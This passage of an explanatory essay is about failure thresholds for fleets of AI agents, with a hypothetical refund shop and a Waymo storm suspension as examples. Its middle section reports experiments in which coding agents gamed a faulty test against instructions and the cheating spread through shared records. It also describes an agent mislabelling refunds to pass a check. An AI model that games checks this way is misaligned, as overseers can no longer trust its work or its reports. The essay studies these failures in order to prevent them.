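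Review by a model can work well when the task is to enforce a clear rule, because it is easier to tell that a rule forbids something than to find the right answer to a hard question. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a reviewer built on the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats still did harm.

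### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. He instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

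When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. After the reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record (34%) cheated anyway. The record still contained working code for passing the faulty test.

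Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating stayed at 12%.

Here one agent's failure causes the next, as in the cascades aircraft designers look for, whereas in a blackout one outside event affects every car. A developer who tests a single copy would measure a cheating rate of 7%, but the rate in a team could be more than ten times higher with the same model and the same rule.

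The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

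A shop whose agents share notes on past cases could face a similar problem. If one agent found that labelling a refund "damaged in transit" got it past a check, others might read the note and do the same. The shop could keep rejected methods out of the notes, though Vaid did not test whether removing them works. It could also start each task with a fresh agent. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time. Fresh agents given only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that started with an empty record.

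### What limits a mass failure

A gradual release, like those both fields use when removing people, catches faults that appear soon after an update. It can't catch a problem that arises after every copy has the new version, such as a blackout or a new kind of fraudulent email. To limit the damage from such problems, the shop could permanently run half its agents on a different model. If each model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass failure per day, mass failures will be about twice as common, but far fewer will affect all the agents. This is worthwhile if the shop could survive 5,000 failures in a day but not 10,000, though the benefit shrinks as the two models share more causes of failure.

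Checks that don't use AI also have weaknesses, but usually different ones. The shop's payment system already limits each refund to the price paid, and a persuasive email will not change that limit. The system may still fail along with the agent if both read the price from the same faulty record. The shop can reduce that risk by having the payment system take the price from the bank's record of the original payment.

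Limiting the total number of actions all the agents can take per minute gives people time to notice a failure. Ten thousand refunds a day is about seven a minute, so a limit of 20 a minute would leave room for normal busy periods. If every agent went wrong at once, the shop would send at most 200 bad refunds in ten minutes. But a rush of legitimate refunds after a holiday would also hit the limit. And if the shop responds by stopping the agents, all their work goes to staff at once, which is the problem Waymo had.

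The most direct way to handle such a surge is to keep spare staff, but this is expensive because most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of machines that might need help is often cheaper. Before a storm in November 2026, Waymo cut the number of cars on the road, then paused its Bay Area service when streets flooded, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still got stuck. The shop can simply let most refunds queue until its staff catch up.

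People are also better at spotting mass failures than rare ones. Suppose an employee checks 20 random refunds from each hour's batch during the one-hour hold described earlier. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, the employee has only a 2% chance of seeing an error. If a shared fault makes a tenth of them wrong, the chance is 88%, and if all of them are wrong, the employee will see an error on the first check. A sample far too small to show that the agent meets the shop's threshold per refund can therefore stop most of the wrong refunds in a mass failure before the shop pays them. But to recognise an error, the employee needs information that doesn't come from the agent.

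### A threshold for the whole fleet

One objection to a separate fleet threshold is that an average already counts every failure. If 10,000 customers each receive a clumsy reply, the total annoyance is much the same whether the replies arrive in one day or over 27 years. A threshold per task is enough for harms that simply add up like this.

Other harms grow faster than the number of failures. An ambulance can detour around one stalled car, but dozens of stalled cars can block the detours too. A shop loses little from one wrong refund of $200, while 10,000 in a day would cost it $2 million if nothing stopped them. In these cases, an operator needs a second threshold that limits how many failures may happen together and how often.

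Aviation rules partly address simultaneous failures. Their catastrophic limit covers every aircraft of a type, and the FAA warns in its circular that several minor failures can combine into a hazardous one. But the probability limits add up failures on individual aircraft and don't set a separate limit for many aircraft failing on the same day. In its filing on the blackout, San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, arguing that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't set a numerical limit either.

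For the shop, the pair of thresholds might look like this:

| | Per task | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | One undeserved refund | More than 500 undeserved refunds from one cause |
| Highest rate | 1 in 1,000 | Once in ten years |
| Unit of exposure | Refunds | Days on which the fleet operates |
| Clean record needed to prove it | 3,000 refunds | 30 years |

The shop can test the first threshold in a day. It can't wait 30 years to test the second, so it has to argue from the design that the system meets it, as aircraft makers do for catastrophic failures. The agents issue about 420 refunds an hour, and a fault that affects every refund should be found during the hourly hold, before the first batch is paid. A fault that affects only a tenth of refunds would produce about 42 bad ones an hour, so the hourly check would have to miss it 12 times in a row for the total to pass 500. That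 is very unlikely if each check has an 88% chance of finding the fault.

This argument fails if the hold stops working without anyone noticing or the employee approves the samples without checking them. The shop can test for both by occasionally planting an hour's worth of bad refunds in a copy of the system and counting how many get through. San Francisco similarly asked regulators to have robotaxi companies rehearse emergencies with the city, on the road if necessary.
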